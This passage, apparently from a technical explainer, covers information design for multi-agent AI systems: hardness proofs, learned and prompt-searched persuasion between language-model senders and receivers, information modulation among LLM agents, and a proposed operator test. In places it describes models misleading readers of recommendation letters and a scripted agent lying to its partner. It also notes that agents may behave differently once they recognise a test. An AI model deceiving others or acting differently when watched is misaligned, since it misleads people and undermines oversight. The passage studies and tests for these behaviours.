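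Dughmi and Xu prove that guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best public payoff, such as a half or a tenth, is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof for security games from *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games* (Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi, 2020). A defender knows which locations hold treasures and guards some locations each round while an attacker watches. In the long run, the defender's moves reveal what it knows. It can do no better than if a trusted adviser had published the best public message at the start, so working out how well it can do means solving a public disclosure problem. That problem is NP-hard even if all the treasures, locations and guards are alike.

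The difficulty extends beyond security games. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (2015) proves that for two-player zero-sum games in general, even getting within a certain small percentage of the best public payoff is NP-hard.

Public policies are much easier to compute when there are few states. With two states, a single probability describes what agents believe after a public message. If each of twenty agents switches action at its own threshold, the designer only has to consider those twenty probabilities, plus 0 and 1. According to *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Xu found an efficient method for any fixed number of states, under a technical condition. But each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten facts about a tool produce 1,024 states. Other kinds of structure can help too. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum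 and Network Routing Games* (2015) gives an efficient approximation for one class of security games.

An operator with three agents and two states can solve its disclosure problem exactly. An operator with many agents and many facts can merge states that call for the same actions, or use a program that learns a policy.

### Learning a policy by trial and error

A linear program also requires the operator to know the prior and every agent's payoffs. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement by having the agents learn through trial and error. The sender is a neural network that sees the state and sends a message. The receiver is another network that sees the message, and perhaps part of the state, and then acts. Over many rounds, both adjust their behaviour to earn more reward.

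Simple versions of this training tend to fail. Early messages are nearly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to make them informative. Lin and colleagues therefore have the sender take into account how a different message would have changed the receiver's choice. They also penalise the sender if the receiver would have got a higher reward by responding as if it had received some other message. This penalty serves the same purpose as the obedience constraint but doesn't require messages to recommend an action. They avoid direct recommendations because a learning receiver that gets some bad ones may stop following them altogether.

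In one test, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and an employer wants to hire only the strong ones. This is the marketplace problem with a prior of 1/3, and the professor's best policy gets two-thirds of the students hired. Senders trained with the penalty learned that policy. Training without the penalty led to the worst outcome for both sides, and an older method that trains the sender to help the receiver led to full disclosure.

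The change in how the sender learns mattered more in a longer game on a small grid, where the sender tried to steer the receiver to one apple and the receiver wanted another.

The method has several weaknesses:

- The sender needs access to the receiver's network during training. An operator that rents a closed model from an AI company usually won't have this.
- The messages have no fixed meaning. In some runs 1 meant a strong student and in others 0 did, so a receiver trained with one sender could read another's messages backwards.
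- A receiver that plans ahead can refuse to hire anyone until the professor becomes more honest. Lin and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the receiver a larger gain from following the messages, which did make the sender more honest.
- Training is slow for such small problems. On a five-by-five grid, four runs took up to a day on two graphics cards.

### Searching over prompts

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, a team that includes all four researchers from the 2023 work, leave the models unchanged and search for better prompts. The professor and the employer are now language models, the state is a written description of a student, and the message is a letter. The search works as follows:

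1. Each side starts with a prompt, such as an instruction about the tone of the letter.
2. The program plays the two sides' prompts against each other and estimates the payoffs for every pairing.
3. It calculates how often each side should use each of its prompts.
4. A language model proposes a new prompt for each side that should do well against the other side's current mix.
5. The new prompts join the pool, and the cycle repeats until neither side finds anything new.

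The program imitates commitment by including the professor's writing instructions in the employer's prompt. It again uses a penalty in place of the obedience constraint. Because models trained to be honest tended not to hide a student's weaknesses, another model scores how much each letter conceals and has the professor revise it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the letters, the courtroom and the speed traps. When the program reduced each message to one of two extremes, such as "recommend" or "don't recommend", the results came close to the theoretical solution. After ten cycles, the models could gain only about 0.1 by switching to their best responses. Free-text messages did slightly worse. Removing the obedience penalty changed the professor's policy considerably, but hiding the writing instructions from the employer made little difference.

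The method did noticeably worse when the same professor and employer met for several rounds. The professor began honestly, exaggerated more once this paid off, and cut back after the employer retaliated. Li and colleagues suggest that persuasion over several rounds may be closer to bargaining, because the receiver can reject a policy by ignoring its messages.

The search needs a great many model calls, controls letters only through their writing style, and covers one sender and one receiver. It also trains the professor to describe some weak students as strong. An employer that knows the policy can allow for this, but anyone else who reads the letter would be misled.

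### Changing what agents see at each step

An operator may have no private information and control only how much agents see of one another's past conduct. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) train a governing agent to adjust that amount at every step.

Twenty copies of Llama-3-70B, an open model, play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a random network. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. At the first step agents see no history. After that, the governor chooses one of three views for each agent:

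- both players' last moves
- the last moves, plus how often each of the two players has cooperated in the past
- the last moves, plus how often the agent itself and its neighbours as a group have cooperated

The governor learns by trial and error which view to show, and its reward is the agents' total score. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with showing the same view throughout.

| What agents see | Cooperation over 20 steps | Cooperation at the last step |
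|---|---|---|
| Whatever the governor chooses | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's record | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and the two players' records | 11% | 4% |

The choice between fixed views had a larger effect than the governor. Showing agents their partner's individual record almost ended cooperation, while showing them a neighbourhood average increased it. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents with a longer memory of bad behaviour are less forgiving. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit by testing a few fixed policies before training a governor.

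Chen and colleagues replaced the exact percentages in the records with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often", because the percentages had made the agents' choices depend entirely on thresholds such as 70%.

The experiments ran each policy only ten times, on one model that is now old. The journal version, *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026), also validates the method only on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The method may be less effective with agents that learn how the governor works. Such an agent could take a missing record as a sign of bad conduct, just as orchestrators draw conclusions about workers that show no test report.

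### Agents with a source of their own

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, July 2026) considers a designer whose receiver also consults a source that the designer can't see. The designer knows the prior and both sides' payoffs, but has to infer how informative the other source is from the receiver's actions.

For example, suppose the orchestrator's own test is right for 80% of workers, but the marketplace can no longer see the results. The orchestrator will hire a worker that passed if the marketplace's message alone implies at least a 20% chance that the worker is capable, but it will hire one that failed only if that chance is at least 80%.

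| Chance of capability, from the message alone | Capable workers hired | Incapable workers hired |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% to just under 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% or more | 100% | 100% |

The marketplace can send messages of different strengths and infer the accuracy of the orchestrator's hidden test from where hiring jumps and by how much. Its best policy is then to put a sixth of the workers in a group where 80% are capable and the rest in a group where 20% are. The orchestrator hires everyone in the stronger group and those in the weaker group who pass its test. The marketplace places about 43 workers in 100, compared with 38 if it said nothing and 50 if it could see the test results.

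Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm explores in this way and then commits to one policy. Halving its worst-case average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method requires a receiver with only two actions and a hidden source that never changes, and calculating the final policy can take exponential time.

### A test on the shared tool

However an operator finds a policy, it still needs to know how its own agents will respond to it. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard.

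The operator starts by writing down whose payoff counts. For the shared tool, this might be the agents' total payoff, but the operator should also record each agent's share, because informing only A would give A all of it. The operator should also list anyone outside the system who could lose, such as the tool's other customers.

It then tests four policies on the same cases: silence, full disclosure, the coarse public message ("promising") and private recommendations. It should also test the simplest remedy that hides nothing, here a lock that admits one agent at a time. If the agents were bargaining, it could add a mediator.

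The table shows the total payoffs to expect from agents that reason correctly. In the last column, B is dishonest. It promises to cooperate but uses the tool every time, and A has learned to expect this.

| Policy | Average, both honest | Worst case, both honest | Average, B dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, one agent uses the tool | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Full disclosure | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse public message | 0.75 | −1 | 0.5 |
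| Private recommendations | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Full disclosure and a lock | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Private recommendations are the best of the four disclosure policies if both agents are honest, but worse than silence if B is dishonest, because they send A to a tool that B is already using. The lock does at least as well as every other option in all three columns, so an operator that can install one has no reason to hide anything.

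Judging policies by their worst case can also change which one is chosen. The coarse message has a higher average than full disclosure, but it sometimes sends an agent to an unfit tool. If two copies of one model both go to that tool, the total is −2.

The next step is to run the policies with the models, prompts, tools and memory the operator plans to use, including pairs of different models. For each recommendation, the operator can replay the case and force the agent to take the other action. If the other action gives the agent a higher average payoff, the agent has a reason to disobey, even if it complied during the test.

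If chance decides whether the tool is fit in each run, the operator needs about 170 runs of each policy to tell an average of 1 from an average of 0.75. Using equal numbers of fit and unfit cases reduces that number considerably. A compromise that happens 1% of the time would appear in only about ten of 1,000 runs, so when the state that matters is rare, the operator should add extra cases of it and weight the results to match its actual frequency.

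A dishonest agent might also lie to its partner. Suppose B tells A that the tool is broken whenever B hears "stay away". If A has a recommendation to use the tool, it should ignore this claim, since the recommendation proves the tool is fit. If A believes B anyway, the average under private recommendations falls from 1 to 0.5. The operator can test this by scripting B to lie and seeing what A does.

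The operator should repeat the tests whenever a model or prompt changes, because even small changes can affect how agents behave. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence asking their agents to act as if they were taking part in the scenario, the agents went from always defecting on the first move to cooperating about half the time.

### What the test can miss

A test that treats every job as new will miss what agents learn over time. Suppose the tool stays fit or unfit for many jobs, and the operator tosses a coin for each one. Once B hears "use the tool", it knows that the tool is fit and gains by ignoring later instructions to stay away. If the tool is fit, there is a 97% chance that B will find out within five jobs. If B hears "stay away" five times in a row, it can put the chance that the tool is fit at 3%. The operator can avoid this by tossing the coin once and keeping the result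 until the tool changes.

Agents can also infer hidden facts from what others do. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a defender places two treasures in three locations and can guard only one location at a time. The attacker succeeds a third of the time if the game lasts one round, but about 38% of the time if it repeats indefinitely with the treasures in the same places. The defender must either let its choices reveal where the treasures are or guard less effectively to hide their locations.

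An agent may forward a private message. To check for this, the operator can put a harmless, unique phrase in each message and search for it in shared memory and in the other agents' inputs. The search catches copies but not paraphrases.

If an agent starts using the tool after messages that used to keep it away, that is another clue that it may have heard something elsewhere. The jumps that Vurankaya and Topcu look for are evidence of this kind, but their method assumes that the other source is independent of the designer's message once the state is known, which isn't true of a forwarded copy.

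Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and a test may miss rare leaks. If 300 runs produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 jobs a day would leak about 100 times a day.
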